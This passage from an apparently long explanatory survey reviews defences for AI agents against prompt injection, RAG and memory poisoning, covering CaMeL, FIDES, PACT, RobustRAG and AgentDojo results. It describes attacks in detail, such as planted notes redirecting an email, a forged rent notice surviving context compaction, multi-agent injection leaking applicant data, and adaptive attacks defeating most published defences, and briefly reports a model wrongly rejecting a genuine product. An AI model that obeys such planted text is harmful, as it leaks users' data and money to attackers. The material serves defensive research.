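notes = find_latest_notes()
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
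document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(address, document)
```

Suppose that the user is Alice, that Alice, Bob and Carol can all read the notes, and that only Alice and Bob can read the document. The labels would then be:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| notes | notes file | Alice, Bob, Carol |
| name | notes file, quarantined model | Alice, Bob, Carol |
| address | notes file, quarantined model | Alice, Bob, Carol |
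| document | file store, notes file, quarantined model | Alice, Bob |

The document's label includes the notes file because the notes determined which document the agent fetched.

Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes telling any AI that reads them to give a different address for Bob, and the quarantined model returns that address. An agent with only the two models would then send the document to the attacker, even though it followed the right plan. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in the earlier design, and Willison agrees.

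In CaMeL, the policy for sending email can stop this, for example by requiring that every recipient already be allowed to read the attachment. The attacker isn't on the document's list of readers, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks Alice. Bob is on the list, so an email to his real address is sent without asking her. A stricter policy might require the address to come from a trusted source. That would also stop the attack, but it would flag Bob's real address too, because both addresses came from the notes.

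Neither policy ensures that Bob gets the right document. If the planted line changes the document's name instead of the address, the agent may send Bob a different file that he is allowed to read.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) states CaMeL's guarantee in two parts. First, the agent calls tools only as the program allows, and the program depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Second, every call satisfies the policy. Untrusted data can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs. For example, Alice might ask the agent to email the team if the notes say that the next meeting is off. Anyone who can edit the notes could then trigger that email, but they couldn't make the agent delete her files, because the program has no step that does so.

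This is an argument from CaMeL's design, without a full mathematical proof. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) note in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL has no theorem showing that its tracking catches every flow of information, and that its creators called formalisation a "crucial direction" for later work. Garby and colleagues have since built a small programming language for agents, with a machine-checked proof that covers the interpreter itself.

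Even a perfect interpreter depends on four input assumptions:

- **The request is honest.** Everything in the request counts as the user's own words. If Alice pastes in a paragraph from a web page, any instruction hidden in it reaches the privileged model.
- **The labels are correct.** If the notes tool reports that only Alice can edit a file when Carol can edit it too, the interpreter will trust Carol's text.
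- **The policies are correct.** A developer might restrict email but forget that a calendar invitation also sends text to outsiders. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, warns that several flows of information that are each permitted can also do harm in combination.
- **The tools and the interpreter are uncompromised.** A mail tool that secretly copies each message to a third party defeats any policy about recipients.

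Policies are also hard to write when a rule concerns the whole task. CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it cannot naturally express a rule like "close every incident ticket before finishing". Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the program before it runs. They turn it into a finite set of states and use a model checker to look for any path that breaks a rule, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft. If the checker finds one, the privileged model gets a description of it and tries to repair the program. The method assumes that a loop can repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. It also relies on someone having written the right rule.

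The guarantee does not cover some harms even when all four assumptions hold. Suppose Alice asks for a summary of an email about a supplier, and the email contains a false claim that the supplier has gone bankrupt, or an instruction to leave out the price. The quarantined model may return a misleading summary. The interpreter would still show it to Alice, because showing her a summary is a permitted action.

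### How many tasks the agent still completes

Researchers usually use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, to measure how much such defences reduce an agent's success rate. Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. Those figures come from the paper's revised June 2025 version; the original March 2025 version gave 67% for CaMeL.

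Other teams have measured a much higher cost:

- Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, got 30.9% with CaMeL and 61.9% without a defence, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. To save computing time, they let the privileged model try only three times to write a working program instead of ten, which they say lowered CaMeL's score from about 35%.
- Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, tested five models. CaMeL's score ranged from 11.3% to 30.9%, and was between about half and two-thirds of the undefended score for each model.
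- *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter, and it solved 29 of 97 tasks.

The choice of model probably explains much of the difference. The privileged model has to write a correct program without seeing any of the data, which is hard for a weak model. The models in the first two of these tests are far behind the best of late 2026. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a version of CaMeL for groups of agents with five models and found that the loss in performance tended to shrink as the models got stronger. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its score on the banking tasks, so a score without them is a poor guide to how much performance is lost under the full guarantee.

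The model can't fully plan some tasks in advance. If a user asks an agent to do whatever is on today's to-do list, the privileged model can't write the program until it knows what the list contains, and the list may be untrusted.

### Approval requests and side channels

When a policy can't establish that an action is safe, the agent can ask the user to approve it. The user is then the fallback, like the driver in a Tesla, and has similar trouble paying attention. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 20 times a day, and an attack causes one of these requests every 100 days. The user sees about 2,000 requests for each one caused by an attack. Someone who has approved the other 1,999 will probably approve that one too, allowing the attack despite the policy.

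Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this "user fatigue" and the work of writing and maintaining policies. Willison hopes for good default policies and a clear interface, because even security specialists find policies hard to think through. A more precise policy reduces this fatigue, but a more cautious one doesn't. In the example of Bob's document, the policy about trusted sources prompts Alice every time, while the policy about readers prompts her only when something is wrong.

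A *side channel* reveals information without sending it as data. An observer may learn something from how long an agent takes, which tools it uses, or whether it stops early. Each clue usually reveals very little, but an attacker who can make the agent repeat a task many times may piece together a secret. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking doesn't cover every such clue, partly because it leaves out some of the software around the interpreter.

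### What later systems assume

Four later systems also limit untrusted data but depend on different assumptions. They are Microsoft's FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025), *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026), PACT (Fan and colleagues) and Twin Agent (Hu and colleagues).

| System | Trusted from the start | Must also hold |
|---|---|---|
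| FIDES | user, models, system messages, tool descriptions | labels and policies are correct |
| Agent-Sentry | user, system prompt, tool code, model before it reads untrusted data | legitimate actions resemble those in earlier runs |
| PACT | monitor, agent framework, tool contracts | each value has the right origin, and each tool argument the right role |
| Twin Agent | user and system messages | a short hint can't both pass a detector and mislead the model |

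FIDES's planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing a complete program in advance. The system hides a tool result from the planner only if reading it would make the planner's context less trusted or more secret. The planner can also ask a quarantined model about hidden text, but that model may answer only in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A policy may then let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer, because the untrusted text has supplied only one bit. This limit is sensible against planted instructions, which need many more bits, but a false yes to "Is this invoice genuine?" is still enough for the agent to send the money.

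Costa and colleagues prove that their tracking can prevent secret data from flowing directly into public places. Their proof does not cover what an observer could infer from timing or the order of tool calls. Covering these indirect flows would in effect ban the agent from any publicly visible action after it reads secret data, which they consider too restrictive.

PACT gives each argument of a tool a role. In an email, the recipient is a "target" and the body is "content". If a user asks the agent to email their boss a summary of a web page, the page may determine the body but not the recipient. Costa and colleagues describe a FIDES policy that requires a trusted recipient but permits an untrusted message, and Willison describes a CaMeL policy that checks only the recipient. These policies contradict Fan and colleagues' claim that FIDES and CaMeL can only allow or block the call as a whole.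 The PACT team compared the three systems on hand-made scenarios using its own simplified versions of FIDES and CaMeL, so the results are weak evidence about the originals.

PACT's more useful contribution is to measure its labelling errors separately. Given correct labels, PACT made the right decision in all 17 hand-made scenarios. When software assigned the labels for 20 real tools, it got 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of origins right. If errors were independent, a call with three arguments would have all three origins correct only 46% of the time. Many of these errors are harmless or only block a legitimate call. The dangerous ones label a tool's output as more trustworthy than it is, and Fan and colleagues identify these as the most important remaining failure. The proof about PACT's rule assumes correct labels, so these errors do not invalidate it.

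Agent-Sentry gets its labels from the agent, which has to report where it found each value. Sequeira and Iqbal assume that planted text may take control of the model during a run, so these reports could be false. Their system therefore also compares each action with patterns from earlier legitimate runs, then checks sensitive values against a list, and refers doubtful cases to another language model. It blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded, and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. Because it depends on past runs, it is vulnerable to distribution shift, unlike CaMeL's labels. A new kind of request may look like an attack, and an attack that imitates a common task may look normal. Agent-Sentry also excludes injections that only change the agent's answer, such as by adding a false summary or a link to a fraudulent website.

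Twin Agent splits the work between two agents instead of labeling individual values. One agent reads the untrusted data and sends hints of at most 100 or 200 characters to the other, which acts. This suits tasks such as fixing a bug, where each step depends on the last. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% of 232 software bugs, about the same as an undefended agent, while a pair of agents that passed no hints fixed none.

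The security of this design depends on how models happen to behave. Hu and colleagues observed that recent models usually follow only long injections, so they keep the hints short and run a detector on each one. They say this gives no formal guarantee. In their strongest test, which used an attack designed for this defence (an *adaptive attack*), the acting agent carried out the attacker's instruction in 11 of the 232 tasks, or 4.7%. When they ran those 11 tasks five more times each, the attack never succeeded, so the failures seem to have been largely random. But if an attacker can try repeatedly, 15 independent attempts at 4.7% each would succeed at least once about half the time.

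### Agents that give each other instructions

CaMeL's guarantee for one agent doesn't carry over to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a group of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. A coordinator could request records from a database agent and send messages through a notification agent. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to also email the data to an outside address.

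The database agent and the coordinator both treated the planted text as untrusted data, and their programs didn't change. But the coordinator then sent the notification agent a message that contained the summary with the planted instruction. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its privileged model read the instruction and wrote a program that sent the applicants' data to the outside address.

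Each agent kept to its own guarantee, but the notification agent's assumption of an honest request was false because its "user" was another agent quoting a database. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, so that the data keep their labels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix.

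A label can also disappear within a single agent. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that labels of this kind are lost once a value enters a model's conversation, for example in a summary. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) therefore requires an agent's run-time monitor to record when untrusted text first suggested an action and to keep that record for the rest of the task. A bank account from a planted instruction is still untrustworthy after it has appeared in several ordinary steps. When Fan and colleagues removed PACT's record of origins from earlier steps, the share of attacks it stopped in a controlled test fell from 100% to 80%.

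### Shortening an agent's history

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches the limit, many agents perform *compaction*, in which a model summarises the earlier conversation and the agent continues from the summary. The summary mixes the user's words with text from emails, files and web pages.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, examined how this affects Progent, a defence that derives a list of permitted actions from the user's latest request. They recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each time, the agent inserted the summary as a message from the user, so a defence that looks for the user's latest message will find text that a model wrote.

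In one experiment, the user gave the agent the landlord's bank account and asked what a notice said. An attacker had written the notice, which stated a different account as fact and contained no instructions. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The permissions that Progent derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%), while those it derived from the user's own words never did. When a stronger model wrote the permissions from the summary, they still allowed the payment in 59% of cases. In another 80 runs, an agent working from the summary paid the attacker 33 times.

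The models that wrote the summaries were good at noticing planted instructions. In an earlier test, two of them marked the attacker's details as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept them. They rarely marked a false account number, because a real notice from a landlord also contains an account number.

Fei and colleagues prove that no amount of skill at reading can remove this difficulty. Let *g* be the chance that a defence accepts an account from a genuine notice, and *f* the chance that it accepts one from a forgery. If the defence sees only text, with no record of who wrote which part, then

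g − f ≤ D

where D is the largest difference between genuine and forged texts in the probability of any event. (This is the measure of distance that gave the loss of coverage under distribution shift.) If D is 0.1, a defence that accepts 95% of genuine notices must accept at least 85% of forgeries. If the attacker copies genuine notices perfectly, D is zero and the defence accepts both equally often.

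CaMeL was less exposed because, as Fei and colleagues explain, it attaches authority to labelled values instead of taking it from the request. After compaction, the attacker's action still went through in 3 of 36 banking runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 22%. It never went through when the researchers removed the planted text from the summary, so that text was the likely cause. CaMeL's privileged model still writes its program from the request, so CaMeL is safe from planted text only if the request came from the user.

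One remedy is to set the permissions once, at the start of a session, before any compaction. But the agent then can't do much of what the user asks for later. In sessions with two tasks and no attack, the agent completed the second task 7 times out of 60 with fixed permissions, compared with 41 out of 60 when Progent derived new permissions for each request.

Fei and colleagues propose a gate that keeps the user's words separate from the summary:

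1. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives.
2. At compaction, it copies these messages word for word and records their complete order. The agent still gets the summary.
3. Before Progent derives new permissions, the gate checks the tags, the order and the number of messages. If they match, Progent receives the user's messages and nothing else. If anything is missing or altered, the agent gets no permissions at all.

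An attacker can therefore block the agent but can't add to its permissions. After compaction, 7 of 40 attacks succeeded without the gate, and none succeeded with it while the agent worked from the summary. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7%. The proof assumes the agent can't reach the cryptographic keys and no attacker can write to a channel the software treats as the user's. The team tested the gate on replayed sessions and has not yet built it into a commercial agent.

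OpenAI had already made a simpler change to Codex. Since 15 October 2026, the program that reviews Codex's actions has attributed summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues built their own version of this rule, and it gave the same protection as the gate when the whole session stayed inside one program. But if the session passed through a file the agent could edit, an attacker could insert false user messages that the simpler rule accepted and the gate rejected.

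The gate doesn't help if the user asks the agent to pay "the account in the notice". The request comes from the user, but it lets whoever wrote the notice choose the account. The agent would need evidence of who sent the notice, such as a digital signature from the landlord, to reject forgeries without also rejecting genuine notices.

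## Answers from retrieved documents when some are poisoned

An agent can know who wrote a document without knowing whether it is true. This matters most in *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a retriever finds the passages most relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. AI search products do this with the web as their document collection. The retriever typically converts the question and every passage into embeddings and picks the k passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

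An attacker can poison the collection by planting text that makes a false statement but contains no instructions. This isn't prompt injection, so a model that ignores every instruction in its documents may still repeat the falsehood.

### PoisonedRAG

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) designed planted passages that the retriever would pick for a target question and that would lead the model to the attacker's answer. In their simplest version, each passage combined a copy of the question, to get it retrieved, with a short invented story supporting that answer. For "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", the story was that Tim Cook had left Apple for the job. GPT-4 wrote the stories and needed fewer than three attempts on average.

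The researchers planted five passages for each of 100 questions in a collection of about 2.7 million texts, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. In two larger collections, the figures were 99% and 91%. But the model saw only five passages per question, and in the first collection an average of 4.8 of them came from the attacker. A careful person who saw only those passages would probably have been fooled too.

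Later work found the attack less reliable in some conditions. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) measured a success rate of 62% on questions from the first dataset. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that the same benchmark found attacks less effective when the collection contains more texts with the right answer. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) found that the attack relies on copying the target question and failed on the first dataset when the attacker had to guess the question's wording.

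But an attacker may need only one passage. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced an attack that plants a single text per question, and the 2025 benchmark measured its success rate at 88% to 89%. In that text, the attacker describes the correct answer as outdated and supplies a false new one, as Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRA-RAG*.

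### A majority vote over passages

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and a program then combines the answers. A poisoned passage can therefore spoil only the answer that comes from it.

This makes it possible to prove a *certificate* for a particular question. If the retriever returns k passages and an attacker controls at most k′ of them, the certificate guarantees that nothing the attacker writes can change the result, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

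For a multiple-choice question, the program can take a majority vote. Suppose k is 10, and seven passages support answer A while three support answer B.

- If the attacker corrupts one passage, the worst result is 6 to 4, and A still wins.
- If the attacker corrupts two, the result can be 5 to 5, and A no longer has a majority.

The certificate therefore covers one corrupted passage. The winner's lead among the untouched passages must be greater than k′. With one corrupted passage, the untouched votes are at worst 6 to 3, a lead of three. With two, they are at worst 5 to 3, and a lead of two isn't enough.

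(An attacker who can only add pages does less damage, because new pages push out the lowest-ranked ones. If the three passages that support B are at the bottom, A survives up to four added pages.)

Voting is harder when the model writes its answers freely, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. It discards the rare keywords and has the model answer from the rest, without the passages. In the short-answer tests with ten answers, a keyword had to appear in at least two to be kept. One poisoned passage can't get "Fuji" kept if no answer from a clean passage contains it, but it can add a second vote to any keyword that one of those answers does contain. To certify the result, Xiang and colleagues run the model on every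 set of keywords the attacker could produce and check the worst answer.

They tested RobustRAG on 100 questions per question-answering dataset, using ten passages from Google Search. These are the results for one of the models, Llama 2, with majority voting for multiple choice and keywords for the other tasks:

| Task | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with RobustRAG | Certified accuracy, one corrupted passage |
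|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers, news questions | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers, general questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

A certified accuracy of 69% means that for 69 of the 100 questions, the answer is correct whatever the attacker writes in one passage. Across the two main models and both ways of combining free text, certified accuracy was 69% to 71% for multiple choice and 26% to 38% for short answers. These figures are lower limits on accuracy under attack. When the researchers planted false passages in the news questions, Llama 2 with the keyword method still got 64% right, though a cleverer attack might lower that figure.

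The defence reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly on most questions. The largest drop on short answers was 7 percentage points. Scores for biographies fell by up to 13.6 points out of 100 with the keyword method, because keywords leave out much of what a long answer needs. RobustRAG also took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval. Both models are far behind those of late 2026. A better model should extract more correct answers from single passages, which would raise certified accuracy, but no model can correct a vote in which most of the passages are false. Certified accuracy fell as k′ rose, and reached zero when the attacker controlled five of the ten passages.

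### Later defences

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) criticises RobustRAG for losing information and performing poorly on complex tasks. Like RobustRAG, its method gets an answer from each document separately, but it then uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and the language model reads that whole set. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents, because it is harder for an attacker to get a document ranked highly.

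If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake, this method keeps exactly the honest documents whenever they are a majority. The theorem for an imperfect checker requires k′ to be at most a fifth of k. It also requires the checker to report a contradiction between two honest documents at a rate below 1/(2m), where m is the number of honest documents. That limit is 6.25% for eight honest documents and 3.1% for sixteen, so adding documents strengthens the theorem's protection but requires a more accurate checker. Shen and colleagues' checker scored about 91% on ordinary test pairs and 70% on deliberately hard ones. Those scores include other kinds of mistake, so they don't show whether the checker meets the limit.

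Tan and colleagues' method, PRA-RAG, converts each combination of passages into an embedding and looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the embeddings. It then gives the model a weighted average of the passages in the combination at the centre. This works only if most combinations contain no poisoned passage. Ten passages make 45 pairs. If two passages are poisoned, 28 pairs are clean, but if three are poisoned, only 21 are, and the guarantee fails.

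With 20% of the passages poisoned, the method answered 71% of questions correctly on one dataset, and the attacker succeeded on 1%. Its theorem limits how far poisoning can move the final embedding. This doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, because two invoices that differ only in the account number can have very similar embeddings.

### Sensors under attack

Control engineers had already studied a similar problem. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) asked when a computer can work out the state of a machine if an attacker controls some of its sensors. The attacker can make those sensors report any values, but can control at most q of them, and the set of attacked sensors doesn't change.

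For example, if three thermometers in one room read 20, 20 and 35 degrees and at most one is under attack, the temperature must be 20, because a true temperature of 35 would require two false readings. With only two thermometers, reading 20 and 35, either reading could be false.

Recovering the state depends on what the sensors measure as well as how many there are. If the three thermometers are in separate rooms with unrelated temperatures, the computer can't use two of them to correct a false reading from the third. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the computer can recover the state if and only if the sensors left after removing any 2q still determine it. For q = 1 and three thermometers in one room, removing any two leaves one, which is enough to determine the temperature.

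The number is 2q rather than q because the computer doesn't know which sensors are false. If two different states would produce the same readings on all but 2q sensors, an attacker could falsify q of those 2q sensors so that the computer receives the same data in either state. The same reasoning explains why a 5 to 5 vote can't be certified. The computer can therefore recover the state only if the attacker controls fewer than half the sensors. That condition is also sufficient for almost all systems in which the next state and the readings are linear functions of the present state, provided the computer has enough readings over time.

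### What limits the number of corrupted sources

Both guarantees assume a limit on the number of corrupted sources, but the limit is much easier to defend for sensors. Engineers decide how many thermometers a machine has, while an attacker can add documents for retrieval by publishing web pages. Engineers still have to justify q, though. If three thermometers send their readings over one network link, an attacker who takes over the link controls all three readings.

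A RAG system sets k, the number of passages it retrieves, but it doesn't limit k′, the number of those that are poisoned. One person can publish many pages and push them up the rankings. Limiting the poisoned share of the whole collection doesn't help much, because the PoisonedRAG attack filled almost every place in the results with just five passages among 2.7 million.

Xiang and colleagues argue that the number of corrupted passages, k′, is small in web search because an attacker is unlikely to control all the top-ranked sites. That is plausible, but a certificate for one corrupted passage doesn't hold if the attacker controls two. Shen and colleagues rely on search engines' long experience of fighting spam. Tan and colleagues say that heavy poisoning would be prohibitively expensive, but they don't test this, and the text is cheap to write.

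A single poisoned page can corrupt an answer when nobody else has written about the subject. BBC journalist Thomas Germain claimed on his own website to be a champion hot-dog-eating journalist, and AI search tools repeated it, as he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. There were no honest pages to outvote his. Gizmodo later found that Google and ChatGPT had stopped repeating the claim, but correcting one known falsehood doesn't limit the effect of other poisoned pages.

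Product recommendations are also vulnerable because honest pages often disagree. If seven honest reviews split 3, 2 and 2 between three products, three false reviews recommending a fourth would tie it for first place. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions, mostly requests for advice where an attacker could promote a product or service. When the top three of ten search results were replaced with false pages that seemed to agree independently, the models recommended the attacker's choice in 24.8% of cases on average. This rose to 37.2% when the false pages also cited one another and an invented authority. Instructions hidden in a page worked only 0.3% of the time.

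Over all the attacks, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the attacker's choice in 31.4% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none of 264. But in a separate test without any attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a genuine software product in 8 of 10 cases. Attacks succeeded more often as the number of distinct false sources rose, but repeating the same source made no difference.

Prompting an agent to be careful may not be enough to protect it from poisoned documents. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) found that such prompts made ten agents check more, but that agents rarely corrected themselves once they had accepted a false claim.

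#### Removing copies

One way to limit k′ is to remove near-identical passages, but an attacker can reword them. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, wrote groups of six passages that supported the same false answer in different words. A filter based on shared words caught every group of identical copies but none of the reworded groups. A filter based on embeddings caught 98.6% of the reworded groups, but it also flagged 12.1% of honest pairs on the same topic. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 1.8%, but it also reduced the detection rate to 85.8%.

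Rewording also made the attack more persuasive. With six poisoned passages among ten, the model gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time when the six were identical and 22.8% when they were reworded. But even with identical passages, the model answered only 16.4% of the questions correctly. For most of the others, it refused to answer or gave a different wrong answer. A defence can therefore have a low attack success rate while the attacker still prevents users from getting the right answer.

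*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) argues that a system needs a record of where each report came from. Even better text analysis can't fully determine whether reports are independent, because separate sources may describe the same event in similar ways and a single source may produce reports that look different.

#### Counting who controls the sources

In *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) count the independent parties behind a claim instead of the passages that state it. Each party gets one vote, however many records it issues. If two countries copy a name from a United Nations sanctions list, the three lists count as one source, because an attacker who corrupts the UN list corrupts them all.

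They distinguish two guarantees. With N independent parties, of which an attacker controls at most k:

- The system always gives the correct value if N is greater than 2k. One corrupted party requires at least three in total, and two require five.
- The system either gives the correct value or refuses to act if it requires all N to agree and at least one is honest.

The second rule needs fewer sources, but one corrupted party can stop the system from acting. In simulated payment tests with five sources, one of them corrupted, unprotected agents using four of the five models made the wrong payment in 72% to 100% of attacks. With the first rule, no model made a wrong payment in 54 attacks, though the true rate for each model could still be up to about 5%.

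Real claims often lack this many independent sources. Among 70,966 people and organisations on sanctions lists, about 15% had listings from three or more apparently separate authorities, and about three-quarters had only one. Even the 15% may be too high, because some of those authorities may share information. Among 450 software packages, about 16% seemed to have three independent sources of evidence for where they came from, but two of the three always depended on GitHub, so no package had three independent sources.

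This approach also needs a reliable way to tell who issued each record. Counting web domains would be a poor substitute, since one person can register many. The same language model reads every source, so a systematic reading error could corrupt several votes at once.

#### Vetted sources

A company could instead let its system retrieve only from ten publishers it has checked, with at most one passage from each. An attacker would then have to compromise a publisher to gain a vote, and k′ would be the number of compromised publishers. The company would be in a position much closer to that of an engineer counting sensors. However, the system couldn't answer questions those publishers don't cover. The publishers must also control their own pages and not all copy the same news agency. A site that anyone can edit would be a weak choice, and Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could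 alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) surveys defences, including less restrictive measures such as cleaning the collection and giving less weight to sources with little authority. These can reduce k′, but they give no proven limit on it.

### Poisoned memory

Many agents keep notes from earlier sessions in a long-term memory, which they search before starting a new task. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), the agent writes to memory at the end of each session and reads from it before the next. A false tool result in one session can therefore affect later ones, even if every later tool result is correct.

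*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a memory poisoning attack succeeds only if the agent stores the false information, retrieves it later and then acts on it. A high success rate at one stage can therefore overstate how often the whole attack works. If an agent stores 60% of planted claims, retrieves half of those and acts on half of what it retrieves, the attack succeeds 15% of the time.

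*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one attack that succeeded more than 80% of the time after poisoning less than 0.1% of the stored data, and another that only required asking the agent ordinary questions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average success rate of about 50% across six kinds of attack on two agents. Agents that read and wrote memory more freely were more vulnerable, and existing defences against prompt injection gave only partial protection.

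A limit on corrupted entries is even harder to justify for memory than for web search, because entries accumulate. If each session has a 1% chance of leaving a false entry, the chance of at least one is 63% after 100 sessions and 95% after 300. The agent can also turn one falsehood into several entries. Suppose it reads a forged notice containing a false account number in one session, relies on that number in the next two, and stores a note each time. A later vote over the three notes would be unanimous, although all three depend on the same forgery.

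Counting the three notes as one vote requires a record of their common source, but the agents in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* retrieve entries without checking where they came from. Pandey and colleagues describe a 2026 system called MemLineage that tracks where entries came from and refuses actions based on any entry derived from an untrusted source. That would stop a payment to the forged account, but it would also stop the agent from acting on correct information it had learned from an untrusted page.

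## Tests of language agents against hidden instructions

A certificate for retrieved documents covers anything an attacker could write in a limited number of passages. Most language agents have no such proof. Instead, their developers plant instructions in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads, and count how often it follows them. If it follows 1% of them, the guarantee is that about 1% of attacks succeed, assuming that real attacks are no more effective than the ones in the test.

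That assumption is weak, because an attacker can read about a defence, try hundreds of versions of an attack in private and send only the one that works.

### AgentDojo

The usual test is AgentDojo, the benchmark behind the CaMeL scores. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated settings with working tools. Each has a list of user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a list of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases:

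| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |

The researchers put the attacker's text where an outsider could realistically write, such as in the body of an email. After the run, a short program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent transferred the money or sent the email. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because text that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

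The benchmark reports how many tasks the agent solves without an attack, how many it solves under attack without harmful side effects, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. The last figure means little on its own, because an attack would never succeed against an agent that does nothing.

In 2024, no model solved more than 66% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best agents. Adding a detector cut the attack success rate to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often attempt the attacker's task but fail to complete it.

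AgentDojo was meant for researchers to add new attacks aimed at each defence, but it came with fixed ones, and recent models resist most of those without an added defence. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that five undefended models blocked at least 92.78% of attacks on AgentDojo and two similar benchmarks. The same models blocked far fewer attacks when the planted text was in a tool's description (62% and 76% on two benchmarks) or in a skill file, which teaches an agent a procedure (57%). An agent is supposed to follow a skill file, so a malicious instruction there looks much like a legitimate one.

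AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *StepGuard* (2026) also uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Some of AgentDyn's data contain helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent can't do well by ignoring every instruction it finds there.

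### Attacks designed for the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Ten were defences against prompt injection and two were against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the work at USENIX Security in 2026.

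Their main automated attack is a search. A language model proposes some text, the defended agent runs with it, and a second model scores how close the attack came. The best attempts go back to the first model, which tries to improve them, for up to 800 tries. These are the results on 80 AgentDojo cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The last column covers the whole benchmark:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | User tasks solved |
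|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the data | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | detector | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | detector | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | detector | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | runs the agent a second time without the user's request | 0% | 89% | 58% |

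PIGuard held up best, but with it the agent solved only about half as many tasks.

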